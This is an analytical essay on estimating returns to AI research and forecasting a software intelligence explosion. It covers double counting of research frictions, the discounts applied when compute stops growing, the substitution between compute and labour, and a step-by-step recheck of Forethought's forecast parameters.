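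If the finding holds, part of the measured trend would stop when compute stops growing. That slowdown is not in the historical data, so deducting for it is not double counting. Davidson made such a deduction for computer vision, lowering an estimate of r from 3 to about 1.7 because a measurement at a fixed level of capability gave a doubling time of 16 months instead of 9.

But the deduction could be too large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes algorithmic progress as a residual, the improvement left after accounting for compute. In an extreme example, better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them, and capabilities then stagnate. The paper also offers a more optimistic reading, in which researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large scales because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they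 might look for other kinds of improvement, and estimates based on historical data would then overstate the slowdown.

### Gains from better data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from better training data with those from better model designs. They took one published model design and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. Over the period, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better designs 3.7-fold. The transformer was already in use in 2019, so the 3.7-fold gain does not include its introduction.

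The two gains multiply to 44-fold, but when Patel and Han changed both together, efficiency rose only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that the gains from separate innovations multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the innovations together delivered only 7.9-fold. Forecasters who estimate the rate of progress by combining separately measured gains can therefore overstate it, much as separate discounts for overlapping frictions overstate a slowdown.

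Patel and Han describe better selection of web text as using up a finite stock, since most of the collections they studied are subsets of the same archive. The historical trend includes the time researchers spent learning to filter text, but not the slowdown that would follow if they ran out of better text to select. Patel and Han also note that automated researchers might learn to filter text faster, because testing a new data filter is a simple experiment.

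A forecast can double count the work engineers do to keep chips busy. In an example from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, a company buys more chips, and the extra communication between them lowers the share of their capacity in use from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then restore the 60%, which they may regard as a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. But an outside observer who assumes 60% throughout has already included that gain in the growth of compute, so multiplying that growth by 1.5 counts it twice. A forecast that assumes steady use of the chips already includes both the friction from communication and the work that overcame it.

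### Four ways to estimate returns to research

To get r from an efficiency trend, researchers have to compare the trend with research effort. Erdil and colleagues compared four methods. The simplest divides the growth rate of output by the growth rate of input. US productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 and research input by 5.15%, which gives an r of about 0.27. This method can fail badly if input grows slowly. If a team of constant size makes progress, its input growth is zero, so the ratio is infinite whatever the true r. Chess may be a milder case, since the ratio gave an r of 2.4 and a fuller analysis gave 0.825.

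The second method, linear regression on the logarithm of the law of motion, needs frequent data. It also fails if output ever falls, because a negative growth rate has no logarithm. American productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, so Erdil and colleagues did not use regression for it.

Maximum likelihood, the third method, adds random variation to the law of motion and finds the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. It can handle declines and sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020 when the chess program Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a neural network. For Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues had 255 observations of efficiency and daily counts of completed tests. They estimated r at 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15, so the data do not rule out a value above 1. For American productivity, they estimated r at about 0.25.

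Erdil and colleagues used a Bayesian method for fields where they had only a single average rate of progress. Their prior for r was wide, with 90% of the probability between about 0.03 and 37.5. They measured research input by the number of people publishing in each field.

| Field | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
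| SAT solvers (programs that test logical formulas) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and it rests on weak data. Erdil and colleagues had no direct measurement of the doubling time, so they inferred it from a finding that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware and from the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware. They also had only one observation per field, so they could not test whether the law of motion fits.

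The outputs differ too. The computer vision figure measures how much compute training takes, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much experience a system needs, but the simple software loop depends on how many automated researchers the same chips can run. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody knows how similar the returns are for training and for running AI systems. Frictions may also differ, because a long training run delays a better training method more than it delays a change that makes an existing model cheaper to run.

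### When the data cannot show that research matters

Erdil and colleagues suggest a basic test for any measure of research input, which is whether the data can reject λ = 0, the hypothesis that research input has no effect on progress. They warn that often no available measure passes. The measure for chess passes (p = 0.004), but the one for American productivity does not (p = 0.13).

A failed test may only mean that input was measured poorly, or that input and output grew too steadily together to isolate the effect of one on the other. But if the data cannot show that research effort affected progress, they also cannot show how much progress was lost when some of that effort was wasted.

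Even a field with a usable estimate of r can have this problem. Suppose computer vision researchers always wasted 30% of their effort, which multiplies θ by 0.7^λ. The 90% interval for λ in that field runs from 0.29 to 6.02, so the waste could have lowered θ by anywhere from 10% to 88%. This uncertainty matters only if an analyst expects the waste to change.

### Research from outside the measured field

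Researchers at Epoch AI have also applied the Bayesian method to language models, using the number of papers on natural language processing as the input. Their central estimate of r was above 1 and higher than their estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning. They made another estimate from the growth of compute and staff at OpenAI. Epoch AI describes all these estimates together as very uncertain and straddling 1.

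The language model estimate depends on the 2024 figure for the rate of progress, about 3-fold a year. Epoch AI now favours 10-fold and expects the change to raise r several-fold. Under the growth-ratio method, r would rise only 2.1-fold, the ratio of log 10 to log 3. Even this may be too much if progress has accelerated recently, because the higher rate would then describe the last few years, while the counts of papers cover a longer period.

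Counting papers in one field also misses spillovers, which are contributions from research outside it. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique from computer vision that makes deep networks easier to train. The direction of the resulting bias depends on whether the outside research grew faster or slower than the counted research.

Leaving out outside research makes the estimate of r too low if that research grew more slowly than the counted research, and too high if it grew faster. Suppose efficiency grew at a rate of 1 and the counted research at 0.8, which gives an r of 1.25. If half of the effective input came from outside, total input grew at the average of the counted and outside rates. With outside research growing at 0.4, total input grew at 0.6 and the correct r is 1.67. With outside research growing at 1.2, total input grew at 1.0 and the correct r is 1.

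Both cases seem to occur. Estimates that count only the inputs of leading AI companies probably understate r, because academic research also contributed and has probably grown more slowly. The estimate for chess may overstate r, because Erdil and colleagues counted only tests of Stockfish itself, while the neural network that Stockfish adopted in 2020 drew on a much larger and fast-growing field. Epoch AI raises a similar concern that better chips may have let researchers explore more complex ideas. If so, an estimate that counts only people attributes to them some of the progress that the chips made possible.

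A higher r does not always make an explosion more likely. In the example with slow outside research, r is 1.67 for all research combined. But if a company automates only its own half and outside research stays constant, doubling the company's effort raises total input by only 41%. The effective r of its feedback loop is then half of 1.67, or 0.83, which is below the threshold. If automated researchers can also replace the outside work, the full 1.67 applies.

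Frictions slow spillovers. Ideas from other fields took time to reach language model researchers, and the historical estimates include that delay. A further discount would be justified only if ideas began to spread more slowly, for instance because companies published less.

### Taking a friction out of the residual

Productivity is also a residual, and economists have shown how to remove a friction from it. Jones (2022) models measured productivity as the stock of ideas multiplied by the quality of allocation, meaning how well an economy uses its people and resources. The growth rate of ideas is then the growth rate of productivity minus that of allocation quality.

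Suppose, for illustration, that better allocation contributed 0.4 percentage points of the 1.41% annual growth in American productivity. Ideas then grew by 1.01% a year, and dividing by the 5.15% growth in research input gives an r of 0.20 instead of 0.27. If allocation had been equally poor throughout, it would have contributed nothing to growth, and r would stay at 0.27. If allocation had worsened, ideas would have grown faster than productivity, and the correct r would be above 0.27.

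A forecaster who uses an r of 0.27 implicitly assumes that allocation will keep improving as it did in the past, which cannot continue forever. An r of 0.20 excludes those improvements, so a forecaster who uses it needs to forecast allocation separately. Lowering r below 0.20 because allocation cannot improve forever would be double counting.

Software costs can be broken down in the same way. In 2019, OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2. Seven years later, the programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project matched its performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that cheaper hardware cut the cost 6-fold, better data 8-fold, better learning algorithms 5-fold and better use of the hardware 2.5-fold. The blogger who made these guesses has no experience of training language models, so they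 are only an illustration. With these figures, a growth-ratio estimate of r that counted only better learning algorithms as output would be a quarter of one that counted the total fall in cost, for the same research input.

Like gains from better allocation, gains from better use of hardware are limited, because chips cannot be busy more than 100% of the time. Forecasters who include these gains in output should not extrapolate their past growth indefinitely. Those who exclude them have already accounted for the limit in r and should not deduct it again.

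The table applies this reading to the main estimates.

| Estimate | Frictions inside | Frictions outside | Frictions that cannot be located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model efficiency, 2012–2023 | Failed projects, abandoned runs, slow spread of ideas | End of compute growth; delays in post-training | Problems with data as opposed to algorithms |
| Data and model designs, 2019–2025 | Slow development of public methods | Exhaustion of web text; problems specific to very large models | Wasted effort inside companies |
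| Returns in chess | Tests of changes that did not help | Queues for tests, which lower measured input instead | Delays in adopting ideas from other fields |
| Returns from counts of authors or papers | Duplicated and fruitless research | End of compute growth; stalls in a huge automated workforce | The separate effects of any friction on θ, λ and β |
| Returns in the US economy | Misallocation, unless modelled separately | Shortage of compute for automated researchers | Any waste of research effort, since λ could be zero |

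## Discounting research returns when compute stops growing

Estimates of r for AI come from years in which the supply of computing power was growing. In a software intelligence explosion, compute for experiments would stay constant while the number of automated researchers multiplied. Some forecasters therefore cut r by two thirds or more, which makes this the most disputed discount in takeoff modelling. The cut is correct for some estimates but double counts a drag that others already include, depending on what the estimate counted as research input and how fast compute grew over the years it covers. The corrections and worked numbers below are original calculations unless the text credits a source.

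### Counting compute as a research input

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI estimated r from the growth of OpenAI since late 2022, when it released ChatGPT. They counted two inputs, experimental compute K and research labour L. In the simplest version of their model, research input is

I = K^ε · L^(1−ε)

The exponent ε is the compute share. When experimental compute rises by 1%, research input rises by ε%. If software efficiency grows steadily, r is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research input, which is now a weighted average:

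r = gS / (ε · gK + (1−ε) · gL)

Ho and Whitfill estimate that software efficiency (gS) grew at 1.1 a year, compute (gK) at 1.3 and staff (gL) at 0.85, in natural logarithms. These are increases of about 3-fold, 3.7-fold and 2.3-fold a year. With ε at about 0.67, research input grew at 1.15 a year. Dividing software efficiency's growth rate by that figure gives an r of about 0.96. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gets about 1 with the same method, assuming that software efficiency, staff and experimental compute all tripled each year.

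Ho and Whitfill inferred ε from OpenAI's budget. If a company spends its research money efficiently, the last dollar spent on compute adds as much research as the last dollar spent on staff. A 1% increase in compute then adds research in proportion to what the company already spends on compute, so ε equals compute's share of the research budget. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, so compute's share was 59%. Including equity pay and excluding staff who do no research raised the share to about 75%, and Ho and Whitfill averaged the two estimates. The method overstates ε if companies buy chips before they need them or cannot hire as fast as they want.

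An r of 0.96 is close to the threshold of 1, but it describes years in which compute and labour both grew. Once automated researchers do all the work on a fixed stock of chips, L grows in proportion to S while K stays constant. Research input then grows only as fast as S^(1−ε), and the law of motion becomes

g = constant · S^((1−ε)·λ − β)

Growth accelerates only if the fixed-compute return, (1−ε) · λ/β, is above 1. For OpenAI it is 0.33 × 0.96, or about 0.32. The factor (1−ε) works like the loss in Burtsev's model, because only a third of each proportional gain in software reaches research input.

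Fixed-compute returns stay below the 1 needed for an explosion whether the compute share is 59% (returns of 0.40) or 75% (0.23). The assumed rate of software progress matters more. Returns would rise to 0.66 if software efficiency had grown 10-fold a year, Epoch AI's preferred estimate. They would pass 1 at about 33-fold a year, which is high but within Epoch AI's 80% interval.

### Correcting an estimate that counted only researchers

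Many estimates of r leave compute out of research input. For OpenAI, such an estimate would be 1.1 / 0.85 = 1.29, which is higher than 0.96 because it attributes progress from additional compute to researchers.

To turn a researcher-only estimate into a fixed-compute return, an analyst has to remove that credit and also allow for the end of compute growth. The researcher-only estimate is gS / gL, and the fixed-compute return is (1−ε) · gS / (ε · gK + (1−ε) · gL). Dividing the fixed-compute return by the researcher-only estimate gives the correction:

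(1−ε) · gL / (ε · gK + (1−ε) · gL)

The correction depends only on the compute share and on how fast the two inputs grew in the estimation window, because the rate of software progress cancels out. The table shows the correction applied to a researcher-only estimate of 1.29, with ε at 0.67 and staff growing at 0.85 a year.

| Experimental compute in the window | Correction | Fixed-compute returns |
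|---|---|---|
| Grew at 1.3 a year, as at OpenAI | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Grew as fast as staff | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Stayed constant | 1 | 1.29 |

If compute stayed constant during the calibration period, the estimate of research returns already reflects progress with fixed compute, so discounting it for fixed compute double counts the constraint. If compute grew, the estimate should be discounted, and by more the faster compute grew.

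An analyst can also double count by applying the researcher-only correction to an estimate that included compute. Multiplying 0.96 by 0.24 gives 0.23 instead of the correct 0.32, because the 0.96 already excludes the effect of additional compute from the researchers' contribution. The opposite mistake, multiplying a researcher-only estimate by (1−ε) when compute grew faster than staff, gives 0.43 for OpenAI, which is too high.

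All these corrections assume that compute stops growing. Suppose instead that compute for experiments and for running automated researchers kept growing at 1.3 a year after full automation. With an r of 0.96, growth in software efficiency would settle at about 1.8 a year (6-fold), compared with the 1.1 a year (3-fold) that Ho and Whitfill used. A forecaster who expects this should add compute growth to the model as a separate input and leave the correction to r unchanged.

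In a recent example, Tadepalli divides software growth of 0.92 a year by staff growth of 0.86 to get a central estimate of 1.07 for the efficiency condition, but notes that the model omits experimental compute. If experimental compute grew at 1.3 a year and ε is 0.67, the corrected figure is about 0.26. Even a compute share of 5% would bring the estimate below 1. The original and corrected figures share a weakness, because they combine data from different periods. The staff figures mostly cover the period since late 2022, while the main efficiency figure covers April 2024 to November 2025. Still, Tadepalli's result that an explosion occurs in 49% of simulations holds only if a shortage of experiments does not limit research.

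### What a count of papers measures

Estimates based on academic publications are harder to correct because analysts disagree about what the publications represent. Ho and Whitfill describe their measure as the number of papers and treat it as a proxy for all research input, including compute, so they multiply the resulting values of r by (1−ε). Chan and colleagues describe the same measure as the number of unique authors and treat it as a proxy for labour, in which case the correction depends on how fast compute grew. The table shows the central estimates under each reading, using OpenAI's growth rates where needed.

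| Meaning of the count | Correction | Language models (r = 1.89) | Computer vision (r = 1.26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research input | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Labour, while compute grew at 1.3 a year | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Labour, while compute stayed constant | 1 | 1.89 | 1.26 |

A rough check favours the labour reading. If software efficiency grew at 1.1 a year and r is 1.89, the count grew at about 0.58 a year. If the count measured all research input, and compute made up 67% of that input, the field's experimental compute cannot have grown faster than 0.87 a year, even if the number of researchers did not grow. Universities may have added compute that slowly, but the training compute of notable models grew more than 4-fold a year, a rate of about 1.5. If the count grew at 0.58 and compute at 1.3, the correction for the labour reading is 0.18, and the language model estimate falls to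 0.34.

Chan and colleagues define r as the return to labour when compute is roughly constant, and observe that this return must be lower than the return to all inputs together. This is the right definition for a software intelligence explosion. But the values they use, 1.2 to 1.9, come from years in which compute grew quickly, so these values do not measure r as defined. In their supplement, they acknowledge that this growth biases estimates of r upward. They do not correct for it in their illustration, in which AI progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half.

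### Cheaper experiments

Researchers need experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. Davidson's research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), uses this point to argue against the compute discount. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. The numbers of experiments and automated researchers both grow in proportion to S, so research input does too, and the factor (1−ε) disappears.

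But software progress also reduced the compute each experiment needed in the past. If OpenAI's compute grew at 1.3 a year and the productivity of each unit grew at 1.1, the supply of experiments grew at 2.4. Research input then grew at 1.89 a year instead of 1.15, and r is 0.58 instead of 0.96. Without the factor (1−ε), an explosion requires r to exceed 1, so an r of 0.58 does not meet the condition.

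This agreement arises because, when an analyst leaves cheaper experiments out of research input, the calibration attributes their benefit to a lower β, which raises r. The conditions 0.96 × (1−ε) > 1 and 0.58 > 1 are mathematically equivalent, so an analyst who keeps the 0.96 but drops the factor (1−ε) counts the benefit of cheaper experiments twice. Dropping the factor would be right for a measure that already counts completed experiments, as the test counts for chess do, provided that experiments keep getting cheaper as fast as software improves.

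A sceptic can reply that only large experiments are informative. If researchers must test an idea at close to the scale of the biggest training runs, better software does not let them run more useful experiments, because developers use the compute it frees up to train bigger models. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller experiments. Davidson also argues that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell over the past decade without slowing algorithmic progress.

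The history is weaker evidence than it seems, because the number of researchers was also rising, which may have made up for the missing experiments. Still, if near-frontier experiments are the input that matters and their number did not grow in the estimation window, a researcher-only estimate already includes that limit. In the forecast, hardware is fixed, so the biggest training runs can hardly grow and the number of near-frontier experiments stays about the same. The correction is then 1. If their number instead fell by about 10% a year in the window, the correction is about 1.3, and the analyst should raise r.

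*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and estimates the compute behind each from the paper that introduced it. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with eight Nvidia H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, although testing some of them required many chips.

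For the other innovations, the compute used rose about 2.5-fold a year. Frontier training runs grew faster, so the typical experiment shrank roughly 18-fold relative to them over five years. This supports the view that researchers can learn from small experiments. However, Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and many later full-scale tests. The study also cannot show how much compute the innovations required, because researchers with fewer chips might have designed smaller experiments.

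### A compute share that changes

So far ε has been constant, which means that a thousandfold rise in labour always multiplies research input by the same amount. Economists often use a more general formula, in which the compute share can change:

I = [α · K^ρ + (1−α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K and L are measured relative to today, so both start at 1, and α is the initial compute share. The parameter ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. At ρ = 0, the formula reduces to the version with a constant share. If ρ is above 0, abundant labour can make up for scarce compute. If ρ is below 0, the two are complements, and research input cannot exceed α^(1/ρ) however much labour there is.

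In Davidson's example, ρ = −0.2 and α = 0.5, so with compute fixed, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress at most about 30-fold. Researchers at Epoch AI had pointed to an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to ρ = −0.4, which by Davidson's calculation limits the speed-up to about 6-fold. Estimates from other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the limit between about 2-fold and 100-fold.

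The limit is very sensitive to α, which Davidson treats as less important than ρ. At ρ = −0.2, using the compute share of 0.67 from OpenAI's budget lowers the maximum rise in research input from 32-fold to about 7-fold. Davidson's example also assumes that the pace of progress is proportional to research input. If λ is 0.6, a 32-fold rise in research input speeds up progress only 8-fold.

The formula also shows why a share calculated from past budgets may not hold in the forecast. The next table starts from a compute share of 0.67 and gives the labour share, 1−ε, as labour grows while compute stays constant.

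| Labour relative to today | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.89 |

All three columns fit OpenAI's 2024 budget equally well. After labour has grown a thousandfold, multiplying r by 0.33 discounts it far too little if ρ is −0.2 and far too much if ρ is 0.2. No single number can replace r in these cases, so the model has to include the formula itself. Multiplying r by (1−ε) as well would count the compute limit twice, because the formula already contains the labour share.

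Davidson doubts that estimates of ρ from the wider economy apply to AI research. Those estimates mostly come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to 0. Davidson cites Jones's hypothesis that firms eventually reorganise production around whichever input has become abundant, and suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks. Progress may also come by several routes, including better experimental design and better tools around existing models, and researchers could choose the one that needs the least compute.

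Davidson also argues that economic studies measure only the effect of more workers, while automated researchers would also become smarter and faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a company would progress six times faster if all its researchers were as good as its top employee than if they were all as good as its median employee. This is a reason to expect a higher ceiling only if better researchers learn more from each experiment. If a model already converts greater intelligence into a larger number of equivalent researchers, raising ρ for the same reason may count the advantage twice.

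Davidson also finds a maximum speed-up below 10-fold implausible, based on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited skilled labour. Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, and that compute would therefore hold back an explosion only in its later stages. With α = 0.5, a thousandfold rise in labour raises research input about 10-fold at ρ = −0.2 and 32-fold at ρ = 0, which is already a threefold difference. After a 100,000-fold rise, the difference is 16-fold. Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year. Forethought's forecast of an explosion had assumed ρ = 0.

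### Testing whether labour can replace compute

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure substitution at AI companies directly. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, σ = 1/(1−ρ). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising company will use σ% more compute per worker. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

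Whitfill and Wu collected 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies increased their compute per worker more than proportionally. They estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, at 2.58, which implies that the two are strong substitutes.

They then repeated the analysis with near-frontier experiments in place of compute, measuring the number of experiments as research compute divided by training compute. Training runs grew so quickly that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. The companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, as they would if they could not replace experiments with staff. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically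 indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that additional researchers are useless without additional experiments.

Whitfill and Wu show that the condition for an explosion depends heavily on σ. If σ is above 1, λ/β only has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, the labour share times λ/β has to exceed 1. If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, which means that each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Human researchers alone could then set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. A σ below 1 still allows a temporary acceleration before research input approaches its ceiling.

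The data cannot show which analysis is right. Whitfill and Wu had no annual figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, a ratio from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments in their data is therefore constant by construction. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute and experiments used the other 90%. The two sources may define research differently. Assuming the wrong ratio would not bias the estimates of σ if the true ratio was constant, but it could if the true ratio changed over time.

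The evidence for substitution is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, σ fell to 1.49 (standard error 0.67). When they calculated compute prices differently, it fell to 0.89. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. The near-zero estimate for frontier experiments changed less, although it depends more heavily on the assumed ratio. In favour of that estimate, Whitfill and Wu argue that if the simpler analysis were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed its result.

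If σ is literally zero and the number of near-frontier experiments did not grow, then research input did not grow either, because additional staff could not substitute for experiments. Yet software kept improving at a steady rate, which the law of motion can fit only if β is close to zero. Progress would then continue at about its past rate after compute stopped growing, without accelerating. A further discount for scarce experiments would count that scarcity twice, because the historical pace already reflects a fixed number of experiments.

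### Newer evidence on compute bottlenecks

Research published in 2026 has not resolved the question. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. They conclude from the available data that limited compute would prevent an explosion if experiments need to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. They say that nobody knows whether experiments need to do so. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls Whitfill and Wu's results inconclusive.

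The evidence is clearer that developers are changing how they use their research compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share it devoted to running AI coding systems for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. No developer publishes that share, so it may still be small. But if total compute is fixed, every chip that runs an automated researcher is unavailable for experiments. Moving half of a company's experimental compute to automated researchers would cut research input by 37% at a compute share of 0.67, before counting the work of the additional researchers. This would be a one-time drop in the level of research input, so the analyst should deduct it from the pace of progress and leave r unchanged.

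The shift also affects new estimates of r. Past estimates could treat research labour as human labour, but in data from 2026 some of the growth in labour comes from AI systems. An analyst who counts only staff would underestimate the growth of research input and overestimate r, as earlier analysts did by leaving out experimental compute.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes several ways to measure substitution. A developer could randomly assign different amounts of labour and compute to research teams, though this would be expensive. It could also run the experiment with AI systems in place of people, or ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or twice as much of both.

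The survey would help establish the compute share but would provide little evidence about ρ. With a compute share of 0.67, doubling the staff raises research input by 26% if ρ is 0 and by 24% if ρ is −0.2, a difference too small for any manager to judge. A hundredfold increase in labour would raise research input 4.6-fold if ρ is 0 and 3.0-fold if ρ is −0.2. No company could hire enough people to run that test, but a company could run a hundred times as many AI agents while holding its experimental compute fixed.

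## Checking the adjustments in a published software forecast

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, lists every adjustment behind its estimate of r, so readers can check each one for double counting. None of its deductions repeats a friction from the historical data, but two partly overlap and another is slightly too large. The starting pace may also need a correction that the forecast leaves out. The recalculations below are original unless credited to a source.

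### The scenario and its parameters

The scenario begins when a developer can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour therefore rises 900-fold. From then on the developer's compute stays constant, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review.

Forethought gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress then happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten do. A year of progress means the amount that software and compute together have recently produced in a year. Forethought attributes half of that amount to software, so three years of progress from software alone would require six years' worth of software gains.

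The model has four parameters. The initial speed-up is how many times faster software improves once the AI systems start work than it did in 2020–2024, and ranges from 2 to 32 with a median of 8. The returns to research, r, range from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. The distance to the limits of software is between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude. The fourth, p, measures how much extra labour speeds up research at a given moment, and matters less. Forethought repeatedly draws values from these ranges and simulates each combination.

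In this forecast, r already means the fixed-compute return, (1−ε) · λ/β. Each doubling of software takes 2^(p · (1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. The median values are 0.5 for the compute share ε and 0.3 for p. With that p and an r of 1.2, each doubling at first takes 97% as long as the last. Software cannot improve forever, so r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit.

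### From 1.4 to 1.2

Forethought starts from the computer vision estimate of 1.4 and adjusts it in five steps.

| Step | r after the step | Was the drag in the vision data? |
|---|---|---|
| Better training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 | Not a drag |
| Improvements after initial training | 4 | Not a drag |
| The number of experiments grows more slowly | 3 | No |
| The scale of hardware stays fixed | 1.7 | No, but partly overlaps with the step above |
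| Returns worsen before full automation | 1.2 | No, but the deduction is slightly too large |

The increase to 2.8 converts training efficiency into research labour. A developer that doubles its training efficiency can train a more capable model on the same chips. Forethought estimates that this helps research as much as doubling the number of AI researchers about twice. Small machine learning experiments suggest 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. The increase to 4 accounts for fine-tuning, prompting and better tools, which the vision data left out.

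Forethought makes the same two adjustments to the recent pace of progress as it does to r, shortening the doubling time of software from 8 or 9 months to 6 and then to 3. This is consistent, because r is proportional to the pace of progress for a given growth in research input, so raising one requires raising the other.

### Whether the two compute deductions are distinct

Compute grew throughout the years that the vision data cover, so both compute deductions are for frictions that the data don't already reflect. But the two deductions could still overlap.

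Forethought cuts r from 4 to 3 because the number of experiments grows more slowly once compute stops growing. The size of the cut is a judgement. Forethought limits it to a quarter because the number of near-frontier experiments did not grow in the past either, and because work after initial training depends less on experiments.

The cut from 3 to 1.7 accounts for the growing scale of hardware. Each larger generation of machines let researchers look for algorithms that work only at that scale, where nobody had searched before. Forethought bases the size of the cut on two doubling times in computer vision, 16 months and 9 months. The 16-month figure was measured at a fixed level of performance. The two measurements also differ in period and method, so the ratio of 9 to 16 may reflect more than hardware scale. Forethought adds that a fixed level of performance is not quite the same as fixed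 hardware, because the compute needed to reach that level falls over time.

The number of experiments and their scale can change separately, as when a developer splits its machines among more, smaller experiments. Larger machines helped past progress in two ways. They made existing inventions more valuable, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, regardless of the number of experiments. They also let researchers discover ideas that they could not have tested before. This second effect is part of how experimental compute contributes to progress, so a deduction for the end of growth in experimental compute may already include it.

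If the two deductions do not overlap at all, the final r is 1.2. If the larger one, for hardware, already includes all of the smaller one, only the hardware deduction should remain, and r is 1.6. Forethought's earlier paper on automated AI research discussed both problems as one objection and made one deduction, from a range of about 1–4 to about 0.5–2. The same halving here would give a final r of 1.4.

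Another check is to compare Forethought's two cuts, which multiply to 0.42, with the correction for estimates that counted only researchers. With the forecast's own compute share of 0.5 and OpenAI's growth rates, that correction is 0.40, so the two cuts together are about the size of a single full compute correction. With the compute share of 0.67 from OpenAI's budget, the correction is 0.24, so the two cuts are too small even if they don't overlap.

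### Removing one step at a time

The next table shows how much each deduction matters. The last column gives the chance that progress accelerates at all after the initial jump, assuming r keeps the same proportional spread as in the forecast (threefold in each direction). The last deduction is treated as a 30% cut because its size depends on the starting value of r.

| Change to the forecast | Median r | Chance that r is above 1 |
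|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 58% |
| Without the experiments step | 1.6 | 71% |
| Without the hardware-scale step | 2.1 | 84% |
| Without the worsening-returns step | 1.7 | 74% |
| Without either compute step | 2.8 | 97% |
| One-third factor in place of both compute steps | 0.93 | 47% |
| One-third factor on top of all steps | 0.4 | 8% |

The last row multiplies the final r of 1.2 by one third, the labour share that Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI. The result, 0.4, double counts compute, because the two compute steps have already lowered the estimate. An analyst who prefers the one-third factor should first remove those two steps, which brings r back to 2.8, and then multiply to get 0.93.

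Both results are below 1, but they imply very different forecasts. If p is 0.3 and r stays constant, software progress after ten doublings is 15% slower when r is 0.93 and 96% slower when r is 0.4. The lower figure could still be roughly right for other reasons. For example, an analyst who believes that the hardware-scale step mainly reflects old inventions becoming more valuable could keep that step alongside the one-third factor, which would give about 0.5, but would need to argue that the two adjustments are distinct.

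Forethought also checks its estimate by leaving out capability gains and counting only improvements in how efficiently AI systems run. This gives an r of about 1 to 2, and Forethought concludes that r is still fairly likely to exceed 1. But the check omits all three downward adjustments, which is an error because the end of compute growth affects efficiency gains too. Including the adjustments would lower the range to about 0.3 to 0.6, so the check offers little support for an explosion with fixed compute.

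### Returns that worsen before full automation

The last deduction lowers r from 1.7 to 1.2 to allow for software progress between now and full automation. Forethought notes that returns diminish faster in most fields than in software, and suggests that software may come to resemble other fields as it matures. Forethought assumes that r falls steadily to zero over the roughly ten orders of magnitude left before software reaches its limits. Three orders of magnitude of progress by 2030 would then lower r by 30%.

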